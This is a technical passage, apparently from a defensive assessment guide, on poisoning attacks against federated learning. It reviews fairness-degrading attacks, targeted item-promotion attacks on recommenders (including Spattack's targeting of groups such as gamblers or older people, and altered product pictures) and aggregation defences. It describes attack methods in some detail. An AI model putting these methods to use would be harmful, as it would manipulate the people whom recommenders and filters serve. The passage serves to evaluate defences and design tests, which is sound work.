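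Here $\theta_k$ is the angle between the client's update and the reference model's update, so the cosine is 1 when they point the same way. $F_k$ is now the recall gap of the client's model on the server's own records, and $\tau$ controls how heavily unfairness counts. The server averages only the updates whose score exceeds a threshold. If $\tau = 5$ and two clients both have a cosine of 0.8, the one with a gap of 5 points scores 0.62 and the one with a gap of 40 points scores 0.11, so a threshold of 0.3 would exclude only the second.

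Li and colleagues used 100 clients, picked 20 per round and made 20% of them malicious. These are the recall gaps in points, with accuracy in brackets, on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, when clients had uneven data. The groups are African-American defendants and all others, and all the methods used weights to balance the groups:

| Method | No attack | Swapped groups | Both attacks by every malicious client | Attacks divided among them |
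|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 15.2 (65.5%) | 40.9 (64.9%) | 1.9 (52.0%) | 3.4 (54.6%) |
| Median | 19.4 (65.7%) | 13.9 (65.4%) | 22.7 (65.6%) | 25.8 (65.3%) |
| FLTrust with FairGuard | 16.7 (64.2%) | 15.4 (63.8%) | 15.4 (64.8%) | 23.9 (63.7%) |
| GuardFed | 4.7 (66.1%) | 0.4 (65.2%) | 3.7 (65.8%) | 5.5 (65.8%) |

FairGuard is an earlier defence against swapped groups. Adding it to FLTrust did not achieve what GuardFed did.

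The small gaps under plain averaging in the last two columns are misleading, because a model that has almost stopped working treats both groups equally badly. Li and colleagues therefore ignore the gap when accuracy on COMPAS is below 60%, and an assessor needs a similar minimum accuracy.

A client can swap group labels without controlling the training program, yet doing so widened the gap under plain averaging by 26 points. The attack probably worked because the clients used the group labels to balance their training, so false labels made the correction harm the people it should protect. A platform that adds a fairness correction should test what happens when clients report false group labels.

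GuardFed's results are promising, but Li and colleagues tested it against a simpler attack than EAB-FL. GuardFed's gap on COMPAS was smaller with swapped groups than without any attack, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance. The server has to examine each client's model, so ordinary secure aggregation would prevent it from computing the scores. The method also depends on choosing $\tau$ well, since training broke down in one test when unfairness was weighted too heavily.

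All the experiments used tabular records and two groups, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the method works on images. It is also unclear how much trusted data a larger system would need. One per cent of the 48,842 Adult records is under 500, but 1% of 100 million photographs is a million, and each would need a correct label and a correct group. A few thousand might be enough if the number matters more than the percentage, but the experiments do not show whether it does.

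### What Fairis proves

Trivedi and colleagues propose a defence called Fairis, which needs no trusted data on the server. Each client measures the recall gap of its own model on its own data and reports it with its update. The server then sets the weights:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} (\eta - F_j)}$$

$K$ is the number of clients, $F_k$ is the gap that client $k$ reports, and $\eta$ is a number slightly greater than 1. In the paper's example, three clients report gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18, and $\eta$ is 1.01. The numerators are 0.16, 0.79 and 0.83, which add up to 1.78, so the clients' weights are 9%, 44% and 47%. Equal weighting would have given the unfair client 33% instead of 9%.

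The proofs follow from the formula. If the other clients' gaps stay the same, raising $F_k$ reduces client $k$'s numerator and its share of the total, so an unfair client always gets less weight than it would if it were perfectly fair. The same is true of the combined weight of several malicious clients. Because $\eta$ is greater than 1 and no gap exceeds 1, no client's weight reaches zero. Honest clients whose data happens to produce a large gap therefore still contribute to the model.

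Even a client with a small weight could do harm by sending an enormous update, so Fairis shrinks any update longer than a limit $C$. A client with weight $\omega_k$ can then move the model by at most $\omega_k C$ in one round. These movements can still add up over many rounds, and the proof does not limit how unfair the final model may become.

The threat model assumes that malicious clients are a minority, keep their accuracy close to normal, and cannot read other clients' data, and that the server follows the protocol. The most important assumption is that every client reports its gap honestly. If the unfair client in the example reported 0 instead of 0.85, its weight would be 1.01 / 2.63, or 38%, more than either honest client's. Even a correct program would compute the wrong gap if the client's data had false group labels. One author checked the proofs with the Lean proof assistant, which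 rules out mistakes in the algebra but not false reports from clients.

The experiments show a second limit, which holds even when clients do report honestly. The formula can be rewritten as

$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\bar{F} - F_k}{K\eta - \sum_j F_j}$$

where $\bar{F}$ is the average gap. A client gets more than an equal share whenever its gap is below average. If two honest clients have gaps of 0.6 and 0.7 and the attacker's is 0.5, the attacker gets 41% of the weight.

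Results were similar in tests with one malicious client among three. On Taiwanese credit records, Fairis reduced the attacker's weight from 33% to 20%, even though the attacker's accuracy was within a point of normal. On the Adult records, Fairis gave the attacker slightly more than a third of the weight in three of four tests because the honest clients' gaps were larger. The attacker's accuracy was more than five points from normal in all four, so an ordinary accuracy check might have detected it when Fairis didn't.

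Reducing the attacker's weight also did not reliably protect people. Under the strongest attack, the honest clients' recall gap on the Taiwanese records stayed between 41 and 54 points whichever rule the server used. Another limitation of these poisoning tests is that clients shared only two layers of the network. In ordinary federated learning they share the whole network, so the effect of an attack could be quite different.

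Fairis can also make the model less fair when there is no attacker. With five clients sharing the whole network, the gap on a small set of German credit records was 25 points under Fairis and 10 under plain averaging, because Fairis ignores how much data each client has. A version that multiplies each score by the client's number of examples removed the difference, and the proofs still hold for it.

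Trivedi and colleagues also proved that an attacker can exploit FairFed by matching the average gap, staying unfair without losing weight. In practice, the attacker's weight on the German records rose only from 34.2% to 34.9%, and it had to give up almost four-fifths of the unfairness it could otherwise achieve. They call FairTrade the strongest published competitor and consider a direct comparison with it the most important experiment missing from their paper.

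### From 30 clients to a million

The federations in all these experiments were small. If clients have equal weight, one of them controls this much of the average:

| Federation | Weight in a round it joins | How often it joins | Average weight per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clients | 33% | Every round | 33% |
| 10 clients | 10% | Every round | 10% |
| 30 clients | 3.3% | Every round | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 clients, all in each round | 0.0001% | Every round | 0.0001% |
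| 1,000,000 clients, 1,000 in each round | 0.1% | One round in 1,000 | 0.0001% |

In a federation of a million clients, an attacker would need about 33,000 malicious clients to match the weight of one client in 30, and 100,000 to match one in ten. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 a realistic limit for model poisoning on phones. All the attacks that kept accuracy high used a malicious share of at least 10%, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about a large federation of phones.

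An attacker whose clients carry little weight in the average can compensate with model replacement, which scales up their updates, but only if the server does not cap update size. Under a cap, the attacker has to rely on the share of clients they control.

Large systems are still worth testing. The hypothetical platform expects 2,000 fake accounts among its million clients but would face 20,000, or 2%, if its check for genuine phones failed. That share is not far below one in 30. A small group may also be more exposed than these shares imply, because few honest clients hold pictures of its members, just as few hold examples of a rare label.

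The small experiments are more relevant to a federation of ten hospitals, because an intruder who controls one hospital's training program has the same 10% of the weight as the malicious client in the tests by Kasyap and colleagues. The hospitals should treat a fairness attack as a practical possibility and not assume that their small number protects them.

The studies also assume that someone knows each person's group. An attacker needs group labels only for its own data, and can label a few hundred pictures by hand. The defender needs them for a test set that represents everyone the model affects. GuardFed requires group labels on the server, and Fairis requires them on every client. A platform that does not know the groups of the people in its users' photographs would have to collect or estimate them to use either method.

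### A test on a large federation

To test whether an attacker could make its sexual-content filter remove women's harmless photographs more often than men's, the platform can use the simulation it built for the filter, with 10,000 clients and 1,000 in each round. The malicious clients train to widen the difference in false positive rates while reducing overall accuracy by no more than half a percentage point.

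The assessor tries 1, 10, 20 and 200 malicious clients, equivalent to 100, 1,000, 2,000 and 20,000 per million. A further run with 1,000 malicious clients, or 10% of the simulated federation, shows whether the attack works at the share used in the published tests. If it fails at 10%, the assessor should look for a mistake in the attack before trusting the results for smaller shares. In a separate run, ordinary users should relabel only women's harmless photographs as sexual, since that requires no special software.

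For each run, the assessor measures recall and the false positive rate separately for women and men, using pictures of people who agreed to take part. The published tests mostly report recall or demographic parity, which could miss the wrongful removals that matter here. If the false positive rates are $p_0$ and $p_1$, measured on $n_0$ and $n_1$ harmless pictures, the difference between them has a standard error of

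$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}$$

With 1,000 pictures of each group and rates near 2%, the standard error of the difference between the groups' rates is about 0.6 percentage points, so sampling alone can produce a difference of more than a point. The assessor should report the sign of the difference as well as its size. If only the size is reported, chance differences in either direction count as unfairness, and even a perfectly fair filter appears to have a gap.

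The result would be convincing if the difference grew with the number of malicious clients, and by more than it varies between unattacked runs, while overall accuracy stayed within the limit in the same version of the model. The platform should also continue training with honest clients to see how long the difference lasts. When Meerza and Liu made every selected client malicious for a single round, the difference remained large long afterwards, but the platform doesn't expect any attacker to have nearly that much control.

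The platform then repeats the attacks against each defence it is considering, including attacks in which clients report false gaps and false groups. It should judge a defence by how the final filter treats women and men, because reducing the attacker's weight helps only if it leads to fewer wrongful removals. It also needs to run each defence without an attacker, to check that the defence does not widen the difference in treatment by discarding honest clients' updates.

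## Testing a recommender for promoted items and targeted groups

A recommender ranks films, products or videos for each user and shows the ones at the top. An attacker may only want to add one item to those lists, or may want only certain people to see it. Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Spattack*, give the example of sellers who promote dietary supplements to older people. Either attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so an assessor has to measure who sees the item.

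### Private tastes and shared items

Most federated recommenders describe each user and each item by a short list of numbers. A user's list represents their taste and stays on their device, along with the record of what they have watched or bought. All users share the items' lists. In each round, a client adjusts both its user's list and the items' lists to fit its record better, but sends back only the changes to the items' lists.

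In the simplest design, matrix factorisation, the predicted interest of a user with numbers $u$ in an item with numbers $v$ is

$$s(u,v) = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d$$

The lists have length $d$, between 8 and 64 in the experiments below. The device scores every item its user has not yet used and shows the top $K$. Other designs pass both lists through a neural network, which the clients also share and train.

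A user's record usually contains the items they chose but not the ones they disliked, so each client picks some unused items at random and trains on them as if the user did not want them.

An example with two numbers per list shows what an attacker gains by changing the shared part. The first number roughly represents comedy and the second suspense, though the numbers in a real model rarely have such clear meanings.

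| Film and its numbers | Ann (1, 0.2) | Bob (0.2, 1) | Cleo (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy (0.9, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Thriller (0.1, 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Comic thriller (0.6, 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Obscure film at (0.1, 0.1) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Obscure film moved to (1, 1) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Obscure film moved to (1.2, -0.4) | 1.12 | -0.16 | 0.56 |

At (0.1, 0.1), the obscure film ranks last for all three users. At (1, 1), it ranks first for all of them, although their private numbers have not changed. At (1.2, -0.4), it ranks first for Ann and last for Bob and Cleo.

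Researchers measure promotion by the exposure ratio:

$$\text{ER@}K = \frac{\text{users who have not used the item but have it in their top } K}{\text{users who have not used the item}}$$

If each device shows one film, the ratio in the example is 0% before the attack, 100% after the first move and 33% after the second. The ratio measures appearances on lists, not clicks or purchases.

### Why an obscure item is easy to move

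A client's update changes the numbers of only those items it trained on. Hardly anyone has used an obscure item, so the honest clients that train on it are mostly those that happened to draw it as an unused example. If $N$ users each draw $q$ unused items from a catalogue of $M$, the number of honest users who train on a given obscure item is about

$$h \approx N\,\frac{q}{M}$$

MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings, has 6,040 users and 3,706 films, and the average user has rated 166. If each user also trains on a random draw of as many unrated films as they have rated, about 270 users train on a given obscure film. Six malicious users are 0.1% of the federation but about 2% of those who train on that film. Steam-200K, a set of computer-game records, has 3,753 players and 5,134 games, and the average player has 31 games. With the same sampling, only about 23 honest players would train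 on an obscure game, so eight malicious players, or 0.2% of the federation, would make up about a quarter of those training on it.

The honest clients' updates also counter the attack only weakly at first. Under a common training objective, the strength of a client's effect on the score is the difference between the predicted and the recorded interest. If the model gives a user a 2% chance of wanting the film, a client that records it as unwanted lowers the score with a strength of 0.02, while one that records it as wanted raises it with a strength of 0.98. Rare labels in an image model are vulnerable for a similar reason.

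### Making an item look popular

Recommenders tend to favour popular items, which appear in many users' records and so have their scores raised often during training. *PipAttack* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) exploits this by moving an obscure item's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, towards those of popular items. The attacker identifies popular items from public charts or sales counts, trains a small classifier to predict popularity from an item's embedding, and changes the promoted item's embedding until the classifier puts it in the most popular class. The malicious clients also directly raise the item's score for themselves and keep their updates close to honest ones.

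Zhang and colleagues promoted the least popular item in each of two datasets. The item reached every user's top five when 10% of users were malicious on MovieLens-1M, and when 5% were malicious on a set of Amazon reviews of phone products. The robust aggregation rules trimmed mean and Bulyan did not prevent this on MovieLens-1M when 20% of users were malicious.

It is less clear whether an operator would notice the attack. Researchers usually measure a recommender's accuracy by its hit ratio, the share of users whose top $K$ recommendations include the one item they chose that was held out of training. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy stayed competitive under their attack, PipAttack. Rong, Ye and colleagues (2022) report in *FedRecAttack* that PipAttack cut the hit ratio by more than a quarter, from 59% to 44%. But three other attacks in the same comparison gave almost the same hit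 ratio, as did every malicious share from 10% to 40%, so some of the loss may come from differences between the set-ups. When Yan and colleagues ran PipAttack on MovieLens-1M with 0.1% of users malicious, the hit ratio fell by about 9%.

Later attacks infer popularity from the numbers that represent each item, which every client receives, so hiding the charts would not protect a platform. Yan and colleagues describe two such attacks. PIECK uses how quickly and how far each item's numbers change during training. Yin and colleagues proposed the other, PoisonFRS, in 2024 for attackers who have only fake users. It uses the average of all items' numbers to represent an unpopular item and treats items far from that average as popular.

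In Yan and colleagues' tests, PoisonFRS had little effect. With 0.1% of users malicious on MovieLens-1M, it put the promoted item in the top five recommendations for 10% of one small group and 0.02% of everyone else. It had no effect on two other datasets. This malicious share is very low, so a platform with weak account checks should also test the attack at higher shares.

### Estimating users' tastes

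An attacker who knew every user's private taste numbers could work out how to change an item's numbers to suit those users. FedRecAttack estimates the taste numbers from public interactions, such as likes and comments. The attacker looks for the taste numbers that, combined with the current item numbers, best explain each user's public choices, and then changes the promoted item's numbers to suit the estimated tastes.

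In Rong and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew only 1% of all interactions. On MovieLens-100K, a smaller set with 943 users and 1,682 films, the result depended sharply on the number of malicious users:

| Malicious users | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratio, top five | 0.1% | 0.4% | 69% | 94% | 95% |

An assessor would judge this recommender safe if they tested only with 2% of users malicious, but broken if they tested only with 3%. When no interactions were public, the attack had no effect on any of the three datasets, even with 5% of users malicious. A platform can therefore weaken this particular attack by making likes and follows private, although that would change the service for everyone.

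The same paper also tests ordinary data poisoning, in which malicious users only pretend to have used the promoted item and the most popular ones. With 5% of users malicious, this put the item in the top five recommendations for 72% of players on Steam-200K, but for only 4% of users on MovieLens-1M and 0.1% on MovieLens-100K. A possible reason, based on the formula for $h$, is that the malicious players on Steam outnumber the honest ones who train on an obscure game by about eight to one, while on the two film datasets the numbers are roughly equal. People with no access to the training software may therefore be a serious threat to a recommender with a large catalogue and short user records.

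*Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (Rong, He and Chen, 2022) describes an attack that needs no public interaction data. The attacker invents users with random tastes and trains the shared model to give the promoted item a high score for all of them. A second version, A-hum, first adjusts the invented users until the item appeals to them as little as possible, so that the attack also works on real users with little interest in the item.

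Random guesses at users' tastes were good enough in this attack because it targeted recommenders with a shared neural network, which an attacker can train to favour the item for almost any taste. Under matrix factorisation, they should mostly fail, because the change to an item that best raises one user's score points in the direction of that user's taste, and random directions largely cancel out. A test on one type of recommender is therefore weak evidence about another.

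The table gives the share of users who had the promoted item in their top five in the main promotion tests:

| Attack | What the attacker knows about items or users | Dataset | Malicious users | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | Which items are popular | MovieLens-1M | 10% | 100% |
| PipAttack | Which items are popular | Amazon phone products | 5% | 100% |
| FedRecAttack | 1% of interactions | MovieLens-1M | 3% | 97% |
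| FedRecAttack | 1% of interactions | Steam-200K | 3% | 98% |
| A-hum | Nothing beyond the shared model | MovieLens-1M | 0.5% | Near 100% |
| A-hum | Nothing beyond the shared model | MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 57% |
| A-hum | Nothing beyond the shared model | Amazon Digital Music | 0.1% | Near 100% |

The ratio ended at 57% but had reached 100% earlier in the same run. When Yan and colleagues repeated A-hum on MovieLens-1M, also with 0.1% of users malicious, the ratio finished at 100%. One difference is that honest users in the original test drew four unrated films for every film they had rated, while Yan and colleagues' users drew one. About four times as many honest users in the original test would therefore have trained on the promoted film and pushed it down. If that explains the gap, a platform could make promotion harder by having clients draw more unrated items, though each phone would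 have to do more computing.

### Making every recommendation worse

A competitor may prefer to degrade the whole service. *FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposed an attack in which a malicious client reverses its user's tastes. The client finds the items closest to the vector that represents the user and labels them as unwanted, labels the most distant items as chosen, and trains on both. This is data poisoning because the client changes only its training examples, but it needs to read the model to find those items.

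The hit ratio for the top five fell by 7% to 14% when 1% of users were malicious and by 17% to 23% when 5% were, depending on the recommender and the dataset. The datasets were MovieLens-1M and a set of Amazon reviews of beauty products. These losses are relative, and the starting hit ratios were low. On MovieLens-1M, for example, one recommender's hit ratio fell from 1.35% to 1.09% when 5% of users were malicious.

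Model poisoning did more damage in *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The paper's ClusterAttack pulls the numbers that represent the items into a few tight clusters. Items in a cluster then get almost the same score for any given user, so their order on that user's list becomes nearly arbitrary. With 1% of users malicious, ClusterAttack cut the hit ratio by 31% to 39% on MovieLens-1M and Gowalla, a dataset of places people visited. FedAttack lowered it by 5% to 7% in the same tests. With only 0.5% of users malicious, ClusterAttack still cut the hit ratio on MovieLens-1M by 15%.

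Both teams found that some robust aggregation rules are a poor defense. Krum and trimmed mean reduced accuracy even without an attack, because users' tastes differ so much that honest updates often look like outliers. In Wu and colleagues' plots, many of the most unusual updates came from honest users.

Yu and colleagues therefore designed a defence for recommenders, UNION, which works in two steps. Honest clients train with an additional objective that spreads the items' numbers apart. The server then calculates how far apart the items would be after each client's update and, if the results fall into two distinct groups, discards the smaller group. The remaining updates go to an ordinary robust rule. These are the losses in hit ratio under ClusterAttack on MovieLens-1M:

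| Malicious users | No defence | UNION with MultiKrum | UNION with a cap on update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 45% | 7% | 6% |

Yu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about UNION and adds the spreading objective to its own training. The loss was under 1%, because the added objective counteracted the attack. This is good evidence that UNION stops ClusterAttack, though an attacker could adapt in other ways.

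UNION would probably do little against promotion, because the server compares distances among 500 randomly drawn items, and moving one item changes very few of those distances. The server also has to examine each update, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

### Targeting people by what they have used

The promotion attacks discussed so far try to reach every user. In Spattack, the attacker instead picks a set of items and targets the users who have used all of them. The attacker might pick medicines and walking sticks to reach older people, or betting apps and in-game credits to reach gamblers. This requires only the items' public descriptions, not users' ages or histories, so keeping sensitive attributes out of the model does not prevent the attack.

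Each malicious client invents two kinds of user, those who have used the chosen items and those who have used random other items, and estimates the taste numbers of each. It then trains the promoted item as if the first kind wanted it and the second did not. In the example with Ann, Bob and Cleo, this training moves the item to (1.2, -0.4).

This basic version failed completely on MovieLens-1M and Steam, where the item reached nobody's top ten. People's records overlap, since younger people buy medicines too, so raising the item for one invented group conflicts with lowering it for the other. The full version makes the two groups more distinct, adds items similar to the chosen ones, moves the promoted item towards them, and adjusts the balance between the two aims during training. Yan and colleagues report these exposure ratios without a defence:

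| Dataset | Malicious users | Target group, top five | Others, top five | Target group, top ten | Others, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 12.3% |
| Steam-200K | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 57.7% |

The abstract describes strong results "even when only 0.1% of users are malicious", but this applies only to MovieLens-1M, where 0.1% is about six people. The hit ratio did not fall on that dataset and fell by less than 4% on the other two, so an operator who watched only accuracy would see nothing unusual. Older attacks were less selective. A-hum, for example, put the promoted item in every user's top five on MovieLens-1M, both inside and outside the targeted group.

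The target groups were tiny, however. On MovieLens-100K, only seven users had interacted with all ten chosen films, and the percentages reported for Steam fit a group of 61. Because there were so many other users, most of the people who saw the promoted item were outside the target group. On MovieLens-100K, 6.3% of the other users is about 59 people, eight times as many as the target group. On Steam, the number is about 230. For the top ten, the numbers are about 360 on MovieLens-100K and 2,100 on Steam. An attacker who wants to reach gamblers may not mind reaching other people too, but the attack is much less discreet than the percentages suggest.

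Yan and colleagues combine the two ratios into one score:

$$\text{score} = \gamma\,\text{ER}_{\text{target}} + (1-\gamma)\,(1-\text{ER}_{\text{others}})$$

The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, represents how much the attacker cares about reaching the group compared with sparing everyone else. At $\gamma = 0.5$, an attack that reaches nobody and one that reaches everybody both score 50%. An assessor should report the two ratios separately, because these attacks have opposite effects on users.

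The choice of groups also limits the evidence. Yan and colleagues defined the groups by films and games drawn at random from those that many people had used, so they did not test whether medicines identify older people. MovieLens includes users' ages, which would allow a first test of how well any set of films identifies an age group.

Spattack was also tested against seven defences, six general rules for limiting unusual updates and one made for recommenders. The median rule weakened the attack most on the two film datasets, but it noticeably harmed the recommendations and stopped working once 1% or more of users were malicious. On Steam, none of the seven defences kept the game out of the target group's top ten. With three of them, the game also reached the top ten of every user outside the group, compared with 58% of those users when there was no defence. Yan and colleagues explain that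 rules such as Bulyan can discard or shrink the few honest updates that concern an item, so the malicious ones dominate.

The hypothetical platform expects 0.2% of its clients to be fake accounts, so the shares in these tests are realistic for an attacker who uses fake accounts. They are still at least ten times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a practical limit for malware on phones. A test at 0.01% would need a much larger dataset, since 0.01% of the users in MovieLens-1M is less than one person.

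### When the item's picture affects its rank

Some recommenders also use the item's picture, which helps with new items that few people have used. In one simplified form, a network turns the picture into a list of numbers $f$, each user has a second private list $a$ for visual taste, and the score becomes

$$s = u \cdot v + a \cdot f$$

where each dot stands for the same multiply-and-add sum as before. For a new product, $v$ may be close to zero, so the picture determines almost the whole score. Suppose Ann's visual taste is (1, 0.5) and an honest photograph has the numbers (0.2, 0.2). The picture adds 0.3. If the seller alters the photograph so that its numbers become (0.8, 0.6), it adds 1.1, which is more than Ann's score for any of the ordinary films in the earlier table.

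The seller does not need to control any clients. Honest clients train on the altered picture and send honest updates, so there are no malicious updates for a rule to detect.

In *Manipulating Visually-aware Federated Recommender Systems and Its Countermeasures* (2023), Yuan and colleagues found that adding pictures to a recommender weakened existing attacks made through client updates, because the system no longer depended only on sparse records of use. But pictures also gave attackers a new way to promote an item, by gradually changing its picture during training. The system was most vulnerable when attackers combined altered pictures with malicious updates. The proposed defence uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise step by step, to clean uploaded pictures and detect altered ones.

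The attack adjusts the picture during training, so a platform could also block picture changes until a training run ends. That would not stop a seller who altered the picture beforehand. An assessor can check for this by photographing the product independently, swapping the pictures and comparing the item's rank. A full test needs four versions: no attack, an altered picture, malicious updates, and both together. Otherwise the platform might choose a defence that stops malicious updates but not altered pictures.

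### A test for a video recommender

Suppose the hypothetical platform also recommends videos and wants to know whether an attacker could promote a betting video to people who already gamble. It has a million users and 200,000 videos, and each user draws 100 unwatched videos for training, so about 500 honest users train on an obscure video. The 100 infected phones in the threat model would make up 17% of the users who train on it, and the 2,000 fake accounts would make up 80%.

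The published experiments are a poor guide at this scale because their datasets are all public and small. The largest, the Amazon beauty reviews, has 40,226 users. The platform can simulate 10,000 users with one infected phone among them, but it should be careful about shrinking the catalogue. That phone is still about 17% of the users who train on the promoted video if the simulation keeps all 200,000 videos, but only 0.2% if it keeps 2,000, and the attack will then look far weaker than it is.

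If the platform keeps the full catalogue, most videos will have too few viewers for the recommender to learn from. It can instead shrink the catalogue to 2,000 videos and run the test twice, once with one malicious client and once with 100 to restore the 17%. The second run exaggerates the attacker's influence on any shared neural network, so the two results give a range.

**Attacks.** To simulate ordinary users who lie, the assessor has some clients claim to have watched both the betting video and popular ones. To simulate fake accounts and infected phones, the assessor tries the popularity route, the taste route and an attack on the chosen group, first against plain averaging and then against each defence. Testing several promoted videos is better than testing one, because how easy a video is to promote depends on how many people have already watched it.

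**Groups.** For every group, the assessor records:

- the exposure ratio for the top five, ten and twenty, with and without the attack;
- the number of people who see the video, since a small percentage of a large group can be most of the harm;
- the hit ratio, in case the attack or the defence makes the group's other recommendations worse.

The cut-offs matter because results can change abruptly between them, as they did for Spattack on Steam.

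The assessor should define groups both by sensitive attributes and by what people have used. Comparing age groups alone could miss an attack like Spattack. Suppose 200,000 of a million users are over 65, and 4,000 users have bought all of an attacker's chosen medicines, 3,000 of them over 65. The attack reaches all 4,000 and 4% of everyone else:

| Group | People | People who see the item | Exposure ratio |
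|---|---|---|---|
| Bought all the chosen medicines | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Did not | 996,000 | 39,840 | 4% |
| Over 65 | 200,000 | 10,880 | 5.4% |
| 65 or under | 800,000 | 32,960 | 4.1% |

The age groups differ by only 1.3 percentage points, while buyers and others differ by 96. The platform cannot know which items an attacker will choose, but it can list those that suggest illness, debt, addiction or loneliness and test combinations of them.

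Each group must be large enough to estimate the exposure ratio. If the video appears for none of 300 users, its true exposure ratio is probably below 1%, but a group of seven is too small to support that conclusion. Users in the same run also share the same item numbers, so their results tend to be correlated. The assessor should repeat the runs, as in the image test, and vary the items used to define the group.

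In a simulation, the assessor can see every user's recommendation list. In the live system, the lists exist only on users' devices, because the server doesn't have the numbers that represent each user's tastes, and malicious clients can send false reports about what they see. The platform can instead run test accounts, some with a gambler's viewing history and others without. These accounts should receive each new model and compute their lists but send no updates, so that they don't affect the model being tested. If the betting video suddenly rises in the first group's lists but not the second's, the platform can hold back that version of the model and investigate.

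## Choosing what the server does with the updates

An operator that knows what an attacker could do to a model can limit the damage by changing how the server combines the updates. The least demanding option is to cap each client's weight. The most demanding ones need trusted data or a record of what each client sent in earlier rounds. A more demanding defence is not always safer. Some defences harm honest clients whose data is unusual, and most cannot work with secure aggregation.

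### Limits on each client

Under federated averaging, a client's weight depends on its number of training examples, which it may overstate. The server can count at most $c$ examples per client, so that client $k$ has the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\min(|D_k|,\,c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min(|D_j|,\,c)}$$

Suppose nine clients report 100 examples each and a tenth claims 10,000. Without a cap, the tenth client has 92% of the weight. With a cap of $c = 200$ it has 18%, and with $c = 100$ it has 10%, the same as each of the others. Applying the cap takes almost no time, but the model learns less from honest clients with a lot of data, which matters more when the client is a large hospital than when it is a phone.

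The server also needs to limit the size of each update. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Norm bounding, or clipping, shrinks every update whose norm exceeds a limit $M$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\;\lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M)}$$

Suppose the server scales down any update whose norm exceeds $M$, so that its norm equals $M$. With $M = 2$, the update (3, 4), whose norm is 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6), which points the same way but has a norm of 2. One client among 1,000 can then move the model by at most $M/1000$ in a round.

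A server could instead reject every update longer than $M$. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows $M$ and stays below it, in which case rejecting and shrinking have the same effect on the attack. Shrinking is better for honest clients with large updates because they keep some influence.

The same paper adds a little random noise after clipping to weaken what remains of a backdoor, using less noise than privacy would require. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the test on several datasets. On a set of tweets, clipping cut the backdoor's success rate to about 43%, and adding noise cut it to about 35%. On Reddit comments, the noise also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 20% to 17%.

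How well norm bounding works depends heavily on the choice of $M$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that limits tight enough and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Their backdoor still worked when 5% of the clients in a round were malicious. Wang and colleagues got backdoors on rare pictures past clipping and four other defences when the attacker controlled the training software and kept its updates within the limit. They suggest that the attacker can add the backdoor gradually. Norm bounding looks better when the share of malicious clients is as small as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, although they tested it at those shares only against untargeted attacks.

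### Rules that discard outliers

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle of the values that clients sent for it. The trimmed mean, as *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines it, also treats each parameter $j$ separately:

$$\Delta[j] = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{k \in U_j}\Delta_k[j]$$

Here $U_j$ is the set of clients left after the server removes the fraction $\beta$ with the highest values and the same fraction with the lowest. To choose $\beta$, the operator has to guess how many clients are malicious. The median doesn't require this guess, but it fails if half or more of the clients are malicious.

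Both rules have mathematical guarantees. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that, apart from constants and logarithms, the error of the trimmed mean is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{q}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the malicious share, $q$ the number of examples per client and $n$ the number of clients. More clients reduce only the second term. With 10% malicious and 100 examples per client, the first term stays at 0.01 however many clients join. The median has an extra error of $1/q$ but needs weaker assumptions.

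These results assume that honest updates vary in a well-behaved way in every coordinate. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that without this assumption, the error of either rule can be $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000. This is a worst case, but it means the guarantee may be of little use for a large network.

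Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define its score for client $i$ as

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i - \Delta_j\rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$, and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the operator expects. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it wastes less honest work. Both require $f$ to be less than $n/2 - 1$.

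With 1,000 clients in a round, the server has to compute 499,500 distances between pairs of updates, each across all the parameters. Because every parameter contributes to the distance, a harmful change to a few hundred of them may hardly affect it.

### The same ten updates under each rule

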